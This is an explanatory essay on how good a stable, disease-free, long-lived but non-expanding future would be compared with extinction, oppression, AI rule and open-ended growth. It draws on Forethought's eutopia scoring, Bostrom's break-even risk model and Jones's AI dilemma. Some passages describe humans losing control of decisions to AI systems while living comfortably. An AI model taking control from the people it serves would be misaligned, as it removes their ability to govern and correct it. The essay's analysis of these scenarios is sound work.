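# How good is a stable, lifespan-extending future compared with other outcomes from advanced AI?

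## The future being judged and the outcomes it is compared with

Advanced AI might bring about a stable long-life future, in which nobody is ill or poor, people live for many centuries, and society grows and changes very little once it has reached that point. This would be far better than any past century. Whether it comes close to the best that humanity could achieve depends heavily on whether a whole future is judged by how well its people live, how many of them there are, how long it lasts, or whether it is still progressing.

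Arguments about this go vague quickly without numbers, so it helps to fix one example:

- 10 billion people, all of them on Earth, with the total holding steady
- a life expectancy of 1,400 years
- no disease and no poverty
- no expansion into space and no technical progress from then on
- a duration of up to a billion years

None of this is a prediction. The 1,400-year figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. The other figures are assumptions, chosen because they are round numbers.

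### What "no disease or poverty" leaves unsettled

A world without disease or poverty could be almost any kind of society. It could have ten million healthy people or a hundred billion. Whatever its size, a stable population of very long-lived people would include unusually few children. If 10 billion people lived 1,400 years on average, there would be only about 7 million births a year, and a town of 10,000 would have roughly 130 residents under 18 (own calculation).

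A stable, lifespan-extending future also leaves open who governs. A dictatorship can run good hospitals, and the rulers don't have to be human. If AI systems manage medicine, production and administration better than people do, people might also hand over the big decisions, or lose control of them, while staying healthy and rich.

Lifespan-extending futures can also differ in how long knowledge keeps growing. A healthy society that has cured every disease would still have more to discover, and it might go on discovering things for a very long time or stop soon after the last cure. The running example rules out new technology but allows new music, new friendships, and perhaps new mathematics, as long as nobody uses the mathematics to build anything.

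If the inhabitants decide after forty thousand years that their ancestors set up their society wrongly, can they change it? In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that past generations were confident about what a perfect society looks like, and that their descendants found the results dystopian. He recommends aiming for a waystation, a society well placed to find its way to something better, and warns against choosing a final destination now. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, draws a related lesson from the turmoil of the twentieth century and argues for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. The same 10 billion people could lead the same lives in a waystation or in a permanent end-state, so they might not notice from day to day which one they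 were in.

Most people also use the phrase to cover only humans. Farming causes tens of billions of animals to live in misery every year, according to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), and a rich and healthy human society could continue this indefinitely. Digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that might have experiences) raise the same worry, possibly on a far larger scale.

The running example specifies two of these five matters, population and technical progress. It leaves open who governs, whether the arrangement can be revised, and how animals and digital minds fare, so any verdict on it will depend on what we assume about those three.

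### What the AI companies' leaders have described

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a good outcome at greater length than any other leader of an AI company, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), much of which concerns health. Amodei imagines AI doing nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments, and achieving what would otherwise take human researchers 50 to 100 years. The results would include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. After that, Amodei thinks medicine might extend lifespans faster than people age, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want, but grants that biology may not allow this.

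Amodei is more guarded about poverty. The "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's income per head at the time of writing. Amodei expects that countries that are behind will not fully catch up, at least at first, even with a strong effort. Amodei is even more guarded about government, and sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy in the way it favours health. Amodei worries about propaganda and surveillance, and hopes that a coalition of democracies can keep the advantage.

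The long-run economy stays open. Once AI does everything better and more cheaply, people might live on a basic income. Or AI systems might run an economy of their own and give resources to humans according to what those systems think worth rewarding in them, on the basis of some judgement that ultimately derives from human values. Amodei floats this as one idea among several, all with plenty of problems. It does come rather close to human comfort under AI rule, an outcome that many people would count as a rival to a good future and not as a version of one. (Amodei also likens the essay's principles to those of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. In the novels, machines far cleverer than any human run most of the Culture's affairs.)

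Compared with the running example, Amodei's picture has much shorter lives and some remaining poverty. Amodei describes the first years after powerful AI and makes no claim about where society eventually settles. Amodei gives no population figure, does not discuss the welfare of animals or digital minds, and mentions lab-grown meat only as a way to cut emissions. Amodei also says little about space travel or uploaded minds (human minds copied into software), explaining that such talk sounds like science fiction and puts many readers off. Their near-absence is therefore only weak evidence that Amodei thinks a good future stays small or stays on Earth.

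The list of benefits has hardly changed since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had made it to adulthood. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which mainly argues for slowing AI development, opens with cures for most major diseases, abundance, and a renaissance of democracy and freedom. The second part (November 2026) lists medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life.

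In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI pictured a future of abundant intelligence and energy in which life is still recognisably human, and people still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and (in brackets) good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Altman has since addressed one part of the governance question by opposing a single superintelligence, in an interview that the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) cites in *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*.

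Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the most explicit about what remains undecided. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) presents artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, as the start of a new age for humanity. Hassabis then asks which economic models would help everyone thrive after scarcity, which values people will want to live by, what will give them purpose, and how the human condition itself might change (a passage highlighted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). Unlike the running example, the future Hassabis hopes for also keeps expanding. He expects AI to make it possible to settle the galaxy, as Wilkins (2025) reported with some scepticism in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*.

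MacAskill called earlier statements of this kind "a far cry from a complete positive vision". That seems fair, because someone still has to describe the society that better health and more money would improve.

### Common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe such a future in more detail in *No Easy Eutopia*, though they do so in order to criticize it. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war. Science and technology advance without endangering the world, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

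The example of common-sense utopia tests a view that Forethought calls easygoing liberalism. People who hold this view care mainly that everyone can live the life they want, don't much mind what they choose, and conclude that abundance and personal freedom are more or less enough. They would consider common-sense utopia at least a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could still fall far short because of moral flaws that might not be obvious to the people living in it.

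The description of common-sense utopia also leaves out how long each person lives, how long the society lasts, who governs it and how many digital minds it contains. On most of the points it does specify, though, it is more generous than the running example. Common-sense utopia has ten times as many people, its science continues, and its animals are well off. Its people are also happy by stipulation, whereas people in the running example are only free from illness and poverty, and could still be bored, lonely or bullied.

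If common-sense utopia is too small to be among the best futures, then the running example, which is even smaller, is also too small. A defender of the running example can either appeal to its very long lives and very long duration, which common-sense utopia does not promise, or deny that size and growth matter much once everybody is doing well.

### The rival outcomes

"How good?" invites the reply "compared with what?", and the answer changes a great deal with the comparison.

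| Outcome | What happens | What the comparison brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out | What the stable long-life future is worth at all |
| Lasting oppression | One person or a small group dominates everyone else for a very long time | How much freedom matters to people who are healthy and rich |
| Human comfort under AI rule | AI systems make the decisions; people live well but cannot take back control | How much self-government matters |
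| Open-ended growth | People are as healthy and rich as in the example, while population, knowledge or settled territory keeps increasing | What society loses by stopping |
| A best feasible future | Things go about as well as they realistically could | Whether the stable long-life future is near the top |

The rows can overlap. The running example doesn't specify who governs, so its disease-free world of 10 billion people could also be one of lasting oppression, or of comfort under AI rule. The word "stable" makes this more worrying, because it could mean that bad rulers stay in power.

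Forethought gives an exact definition for the last row. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of value among all the ways the future might go, weighted by how likely each looks from today. That leaves only a one in 10,000 chance of doing better. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one. The definition does not describe a particular society, and very different societies will meet it under different moral views. One view may favor vast numbers of people spread over many galaxies, and another a modest population living with great wisdom on one planet.

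### Long lives, and what medicine can do so far

A life expectancy of 1,400 years is an average, and individual lifespans would vary widely. If, as Bostrom assumes, the yearly risk of death never rises with age, it is about 1 in 1,400 every year. Around 7% of people would die before 100, half would be dead by 970, and a little over a third would reach 1,400. Once the society had existed for long enough, the oldest of its 10 billion members would be more than 30,000 years old (own calculation). About 20,000 people would still die every day (own calculation), compared with the 170,000 that Bostrom gives for today.

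Life expectancy can rise without any change in maximum lifespan, the greatest age that anyone can reach. As Amodei notes, life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, mostly because early deaths, many of them of children, became less common. Preventing early deaths cannot raise the average to 1,400. That would require medicine to stop ageing or keep repairing the damage it causes.

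Healthy lifespan, the number of years a person spends in good health, also differs from life expectancy. A treatment that kept people alive but frail for centuries would raise life expectancy and might make the world worse. The two are equal by assumption in the running example, where disease is gone and people die mainly from accidents and violence.

So far, AI has contributed to medicine mostly through research. Fortune (2026) reported in February that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, had predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers were using it. Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of the same work, is trying to move drug discovery from the laboratory into computer simulation, which Hassabis believes could make the process a thousand times more efficient. At the time of the report, its cancer drugs were still in preclinical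 testing, the stage before trials in people, and the company hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a drug but doesn't show that the drug will work in patients. Treating ageing is further off than treating cancer in one respect, because a trial of an ageing drug can take decades. Amodei guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers see quickly whether a treatment works. He adds that some existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which is encouraging but very far from 1,400 years in humans.

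### How far a society could still go, and who counts

A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever settle. It is finite because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for any ship to reach them.

In the running example, "no technical progress" could mean that the society has reached technological maturity or that it stopped inventing early. A technologically mature society has nothing left to invent, so it gives up nothing by stopping. The society in the example seems to have stopped early, judging by its life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom mentions that people who existed as software, with regular backup copies, could live vastly longer. If that is possible, a population that still loses 20,000 people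 a day to mishaps is not at the limit of technology.

Whether stopping early matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of how it affects people who exist now or will exist whichever outcome occurs. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, including that of people who would otherwise never have lived.

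If lives in the running example and common-sense utopia are equally long and happy, and both societies last equally long, then common-sense utopia is ten times as good on the total view, because it has ten times as many people at any moment (own calculation). Someone with a person-affecting view need not consider it any better. The other 90 billion people would be glad to be alive, but if they had never existed, that would not be a loss for anyone.

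## How to measure the value of a whole future

Someone who holds the total view can compare societies that are equally happy and last equally long by counting their members. People who care about freedom, fairness or knowledge have no such simple count, so they need another way to say how much better one future is than another. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse provide one by comparing certain outcomes with gambles.

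### Scoring a future with a gamble

A best feasible future scores 1. Extinction, meaning that no humans remain and nothing morally valuable has replaced them, scores 0. To score any other future, we compare a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The score is the value of p at which the two seem equally good, because the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

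Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed stable long-life future to a gamble with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Their score for the stable future is then above 0.6. If they would prefer the gamble with an 80% chance of a best feasible future, the score is below 0.8. If they find the two options equally good at 70%, the score is 0.7.

A mostly-great future starts at 0.5 and a near-best future at 0.9, so this person thinks the stable long-life future is mostly-great but not near-best. To call it near-best, they would have to prefer it to a gamble with almost a 90% chance of the best future. Crossing a threshold has no special value, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2.

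Low scores are harder to accept when they are stated as gambles. Anyone who scores the stable long-life future below 0.5 must think that a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction is better. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the same essay, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of a best-case future. The authors' intuitions strongly favor common-sense utopia. They conclude that these intuitions are mistaken, but acknowledge that this isn't obvious.

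The summary places the extinction a few hundred years away, while the essay places it in the near term. The delay matters because immediate extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and a person could dislike the gamble for that reason alone. The delay doesn't entirely remove this problem if people live very long lives. If people already had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about 80% of them would still be alive 300 years later (own calculation).

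The score also concerns which prospect is better, which may not be the one anybody should choose. Someone might think a 60% chance of the best future would be better than the running example, and still think it very wrong to impose a 40% chance of extinction on billions of people who never agreed to it. Forethought therefore asks what we should hope for. The method doesn't require objective moral facts or consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. As MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), someone who doubts that objective moral facts exist can go by the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

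The running example leaves some matters open, such as who governs, but a reader can still score it by averaging over the ways they could turn out. Suppose a reader gives 0.8 to the version where they all go well and 0.1 to the version where they all go badly. If the two are equally likely, the running example scores 0.45, which falls just short of mostly-great (own calculation, with invented scores).

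Futures worse than extinction score below zero. If a gamble with a 50% chance of a terrible future and a 50% chance of a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, the terrible future scores −1. If a 99% chance of the best feasible future is needed to offset a 1% chance of the terrible one, the terrible future scores −99 (own calculation). A small chance that the running example has a hidden feature this bad could therefore outweigh a large chance that it is pleasant.

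### What the scale takes for granted

The method comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It works for moral views that meet four conditions, where a "prospect" can be either a certain outcome or a gamble:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
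- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are combined with the same chance of some third outcome.

Reasonable people reject some of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory: unbounded value, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Imprecise probabilities are a particular problem for the top of the scale, because nobody knows the odds well enough to find the 99.99th percentile.

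Completeness may be the easiest condition to doubt. Someone might think that a calm society of 1,400-year lives is neither better nor worse than a turbulent one that keeps making discoveries, and that the two aren't equally good either. We can test for this by improving one option slightly. If a guarantee of the running example were exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome, then a 61% chance would be better than the guarantee. A person who still can't rank the two options after that improvement probably finds them incomparable.

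That person can still give a range. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that preferences with gaps can be represented by a set of value functions instead of a single one, provided they meet the theory's other standard conditions. One prospect is then at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set. Someone might be sure that the running example is better than a 40% chance of the best future and worse than an 80% chance, but unable to rank it against the chances in between. They would then value it at "between 0.4 and 0.8", which rules out near-best but leaves open whether it is mostly-great.

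Rejecting continuity is more drastic because it leaves the running example with no score. Some people think that no gamble with any chance of extinction could be as good as a guaranteed good future, so for them no value of p works. They can still rank the running example above extinction and below a best feasible future, but they can't say how far apart the three are.

People who dislike risk for its own sake can easily violate independence, and their scores may come out too high. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of preferring 30 units of some good for sure to an even chance of 100 units or nothing. Most people would find this preference permissible, even if the person choosing values every unit equally. On the gamble-based scale, this preference would place 30 units above 0.5, although they are worth only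 0.3 as much as the 100. Someone who prefers the stable long-life future to a gamble may likewise just be cautious.

A cautious reader can skip the gambles and compare amounts of good directly. Pettigrew counts one unit for each year that one person lives in extraordinary pleasure. His best case is a "long, happy future" in which 10 billion people live for a billion years, which comes to 10 billion billion units. The running example has the same population and duration, so if its people are happy enough, it could score close to 1 on a scale that tops out at one happy planet, but it could score close to 0 if the scale extends to billions of settled galaxies.

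Pettigrew's worst case also has 10 billion people living for a billion years, but nearly all of them are in constant pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. Its value is minus 10 billion billion units. We can therefore use the size and duration of the running example to judge how much is at stake, but not whether that future is good or bad.

Some people think an outcome can be better or worse for somebody but not better or worse overall. The scale is no use to them, but they can still ask how good or bad a future is for each person who lives in it.

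### A ranking by benchmarks

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger published a ranking that uses benchmarks instead of gambles. In the table, "the universe" means the part we could reach before meeting a physical limit or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

| Category | What the outcome is like |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value |
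| Weak Utopia | It falls short of 95%, but is at least as good as a universe full of computers running glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | It is worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | It is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
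| Unconscious Meh | As above, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

The benchmarks for Weak Utopia and Pretty Good assume that somebody uses the whole reachable universe. On the total view, 10 billion people on one planet are worth far less than a universe full of fairly happy lives, so the running example rates only as Conscious Meh. A strict reader might even choose Unconscious Meh, because almost all of the reachable universe would contain no experience. That seems rather harsh, since it would put a society without disease or poverty in the same category as a universe full of molecular paperclips.

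Someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, would reach a different verdict, because they would compare a healthy life of 1,400 years with that of a fairly happy person in 2022. The running example would then be at least Pretty Good and perhaps a Weak Utopia, assuming its people are happy and its rulers decent. If the rulers are cruel enough, or enough animals suffer, it would be a Weak Dystopia. We therefore can't rank the running example until we decide how much size matters and fill in the details it leaves open.

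Only Strong Utopia comes with a number, and even that number is stricter than Forethought's 90% for a near-best future. The other categories give an order without distances, so they can't tell us whether moving from Pretty Good to Weak Utopia would be worth a 1% risk of extinction or a 50% risk. (Soares also expects that aliens would probably overrun humans who never built superintelligence, but that bears on how long a future lasts.)

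### How people compare extinction with survival

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original thought experiment, expected most people to choose the first difference. He thought they would be wrong, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

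Some participants saw only the three outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. Another group read that survivors would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime, depression or sadness. The table gives the share of each group who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

| Participants | Outcomes only | Reminder of the long term | Extremely good future |
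|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 people in Britain | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 people in the US | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

The American and Oxford studies were the team's own replications, and the effect of describing an extremely good future appeared in both. In Britain the team had also asked about catastrophes that made people sterile instead of killing them, which doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, to 47%. In the US the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

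The extremely good future resembles the running example in some ways. It is very long and mostly free of suffering, its population only recovers to its original size, and its description doesn't mention settling space. Many people evidently think it would be very bad to lose a future like this, even if it never grew.

The answers don't show how close such a future comes to the best one, though. If extinction is again set at 0, someone who thinks the step from 80% to 100% is the greater one must also think that the extremely good future is worth more than half as much after the 80% catastrophe as it would have been without one (own calculation). That compares two versions of the same future. The researchers didn't offer anything better than the extremely good future, so a participant could consistently have scored it at 0.95 or at 0.01 on a scale where the best future is 1.

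The descriptions may also have influenced participants' answers. In the version with the extremely good future, participants read that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever. The version with only a reminder lacked this line, which could explain some of the difference in answers between the two versions.

No outside team appears to have repeated the test with the extremely good future. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70% of people called extinction within about a century bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. Schubert and colleagues had found that 78% of a sample of 183 Americans called extinction bad.

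Coleman and colleagues also found reasons to be careful with the numbers people give when asked about probability. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning made no difference to how highly people prioritised preventing extinction. Since one earlier question roughly halved the median answer, a reader who scores the running example at 0.7 should probably score it again on another day, perhaps starting from a 95% chance of the best outcome instead of 60%.

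### Easy ways to misread a score

A wonderful future can score well below 0.9, though people often assume it can't. When people call a future wonderful, they are usually comparing it with the present, whereas the score compares it with a best feasible future. MacAskill thinks the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between common-sense utopia and the best we could achieve. If so, a future could be wonderful by any ordinary standard and score 0.01.

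A future that scores 0.01 can still be very good. A bad future, meaning one worse than extinction, scores below zero. If a future like the present is worth 1 unit and a best feasible future is worth a million, a future a thousand times better than the present scores only 0.001 (own calculation, with invented values).

People are also tempted to raise the ceiling whenever something improves. Someone today might think that curing every disease would take us to 0.9. Once the cures arrive, the same person notices how many people are lonely or bored, says 0.5, and expects the next improvement to make up the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to having what they wanted and start wanting something else. They take it as a reason to think that mostly-great futures are harder to reach than they seem, because people can't yet see what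 will still be missing.

This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because it depends on people judging better after the improvement than before it. People who have grown used to a world without disease may have stopped noticing how good it is, in which case the earlier 0.9 could be closer to the truth.

Forethought's definition at least keeps the standard, the best feasible future, fixed when our prospects improve. What counts as feasible depends on the odds as a much better-informed observer would see them. If the standard rose with our prospects, a change that made every possible future better might seem to have achieved nothing.

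The inhabitants' own contentment can't determine how good their future is either. They might have engineered themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Even without engineering, they could overlook a large loss. Few people today feel that the world is worse for having 8 billion people instead of 80 billion, and the inhabitants of the running example might never miss the people who could have lived elsewhere.

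## What it is worth to people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and hundreds of millions live in extreme poverty. A stable future with long lifespans would be worth a great deal to nearly everyone alive today, even if later generations missed out on something better. Its value depends mainly on whether medicine stops ageing or only cures diseases, because cures alone would add surprisingly little.

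### Why curing every disease is not enough

An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If doctors prevented half of all deaths at every age, each adult would have the death rate of someone eight years younger, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table (own calculation).

| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
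|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

Curing a disease that causes a quarter of all deaths would add only about three years to life expectancy, because most of the people it would have killed are old and would soon die of something else. Preventing 99% of deaths at every age would raise a country's life expectancy from 80 to about 133. To reach 1,400 this way, doctors would have to halve the death rate at every age about 165 times in a row (own calculation).

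Medicine would instead have to stop the doubling of death risk that comes with ageing. If the yearly risk of death stays at m for life, people live another 1/m years on average. Bostrom bases the figure of 1,400 years on healthy 20-year-olds, for whom m is between 0.05% and 0.08%. At 0.07%, the average is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The two ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years (own calculation), so the exact number shouldn't be given much weight. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point. He also considers it conservative, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might reduce accidents and suicides.

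### The break-even risk

Suppose humanity must choose between never building superintelligence and building it today, with a probability x that it kills everyone at once. Without it, people alive now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from the world's life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400 years. Building it raises their life expectancy if

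(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The living would thus gain years on average even if they had only a 1 in 30 chance of surviving the project. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because the player in that game starts out healthy.

His general formula also allows for better lives. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Building it immediately then pays if

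x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Average years left after success | Quality of a year compared with today | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | the same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 | twice as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 | ten times as good | 99.7% |
| 60 | the same | 33.3% |
| 60 | twice as good | 66.7% |
| 60 | ten times as good | 93.3% |

The 60-year rows describe a world where AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because nobody manages to slow ageing. Very good conventional medicine would achieve roughly the same. Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan lies in between. People in their early thirties would then have about 117 years left, which gives a break-even risk of 66% (own calculation).

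Ending poverty still matters in the upper half of the table, because doubling the quality of 1,400 years of life doubles what a person gets. The doubling adds only 1.5 percentage points to the break-even risk because that risk is already close to its maximum of 100%.

For the same reason, the 97% is a comparison between the stable long-life future and 40 more years of ordinary life, not that future's score on the scale from extinction to a best feasible future.

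### Impatience, and years that count for less

Bostrom's simplest model counts a year of life in the year 3000 the same as a year of life now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth only about a twentieth of a year today. With a yearly death risk m and a discount rate r, expected life is worth 1/(m + r) present years. At 3%, the 40 years are therefore worth 18 present years and the 1,400 years are worth 33, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. It is 72% if life also becomes twice as good (own calculations).

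Bostrom's discount rate covers only impatience, because the model already includes the risk of dying before the good years arrive. A 3% rate is therefore rather high, since it implies that a 30-year-old should count a healthy year at 80 as worth less than a quarter of a healthy year now. Many people would regret that choice once they reached 80.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this with a curve from health economics, on which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Without discounting, using this curve lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. But the curve also implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years (own calculations).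 For anyone who would refuse that gamble, the value of extra years must fall off faster than the curve assumes.

Someone who would risk at most a 10% chance of immediate death to get 1,400 years instead of 40 must value the 1,400 years at only 1.11 times the 40 (own calculation). This isn't irrational, but it means the extra 1,360 years are worth only about 11% as much to them as the first 40.

Some people defend such a view by saying that a person who reaches 70 or so has had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects that it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it today. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't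 show how they would feel after 800 years of life, when they might be bored.

### When people also get richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones finds that much lower risks are acceptable when the benefit of AI is mostly wealth. In his first model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the gain from 10% growth. In the United States the ratio is roughly 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000.

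How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that wellbeing can never rise above a fixed ceiling however rich people become, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on in either case.

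In Jones's second model, the risk comes once, at the start, instead of every year, and AI can halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction. The number γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1, but at 1.01 the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

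| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth barely more extinction risk than 10% growth, but halving the death rate is worth much more. This is because extra consumption soon brings people close to the limit on how good a year can be, while a lower death rate gives them more years. Jones describes longer life and the risk of extinction as being "in the same units".

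Jones's figures are far below Bostrom's 97%, but much of the gap comes from the inputs. Jones only doubles life expectancy, and in effect discounts the future by 1% a year. If we put a life expectancy of 1,400 years into his model, with γ at 2, and hold consumption at the present US average, the acceptable risk is 42% (own calculation). That is close to the 44% from Bostrom's model with a 3% discount rate. Both models therefore suggest that moderately impatient people would gain from a stable long-life future even at a risk of death of about 40%, which most of us would find appalling.

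However, Jones's model is a poor guide to the value of ending poverty. With γ at 2 and his American figures, wellbeing falls to zero when consumption is about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead (own calculation). A great many people live on less and plainly want to stay alive. Jones also concludes, more cautiously, that poor people have more to gain from growth and would reasonably accept larger gambles than rich people, which seems right.

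### What a delay costs

Humanity can also build superintelligence later, when it may be safer. Bostrom weighs the people who die during the wait against the fall in the risk of catastrophe in his timing model. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 1%, it is best not to wait. A 3% discount rate lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

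These waits are probably too short, because the model overstates how fast people die. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, since most people are young or middle-aged and decades from death. A successful launch would save everyone still alive, so the benefit of launching sooner depends on how many people would die during the wait. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, with no change in moral outlook, raises the best wait in the first example from eight months to about 11 years (own calculation), or somewhat less once we account for today's population aging.

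A current proposal involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In November 2026 Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh calls this a speed limit on AI building the next AI, and reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

If AI would otherwise have saved everyone who dies in those 90 days, the wait would lead to 170,000 × 90, or about 15 million, deaths. That is about 0.2% of the people alive. Reducing the risk of universal death by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.8%, would save about as many people in expectation, so by this standard the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least roughly that much (own calculations).

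A single 90-day wait would probably lead to far fewer than 15 million deaths. The toll would be that high only if AI were about to prevent every death and the wait delayed new medicines by the full 90 days. Bostrom himself expects new treatments to take time, because they need clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. Doctors and biologists could also keep using existing models during the wait, since the limit applies to building new ones. But such a rule might apply to one generation of models after another. Eight 90-day waits would delay the final result by about two years and could lead to 120 million deaths (own calculation).

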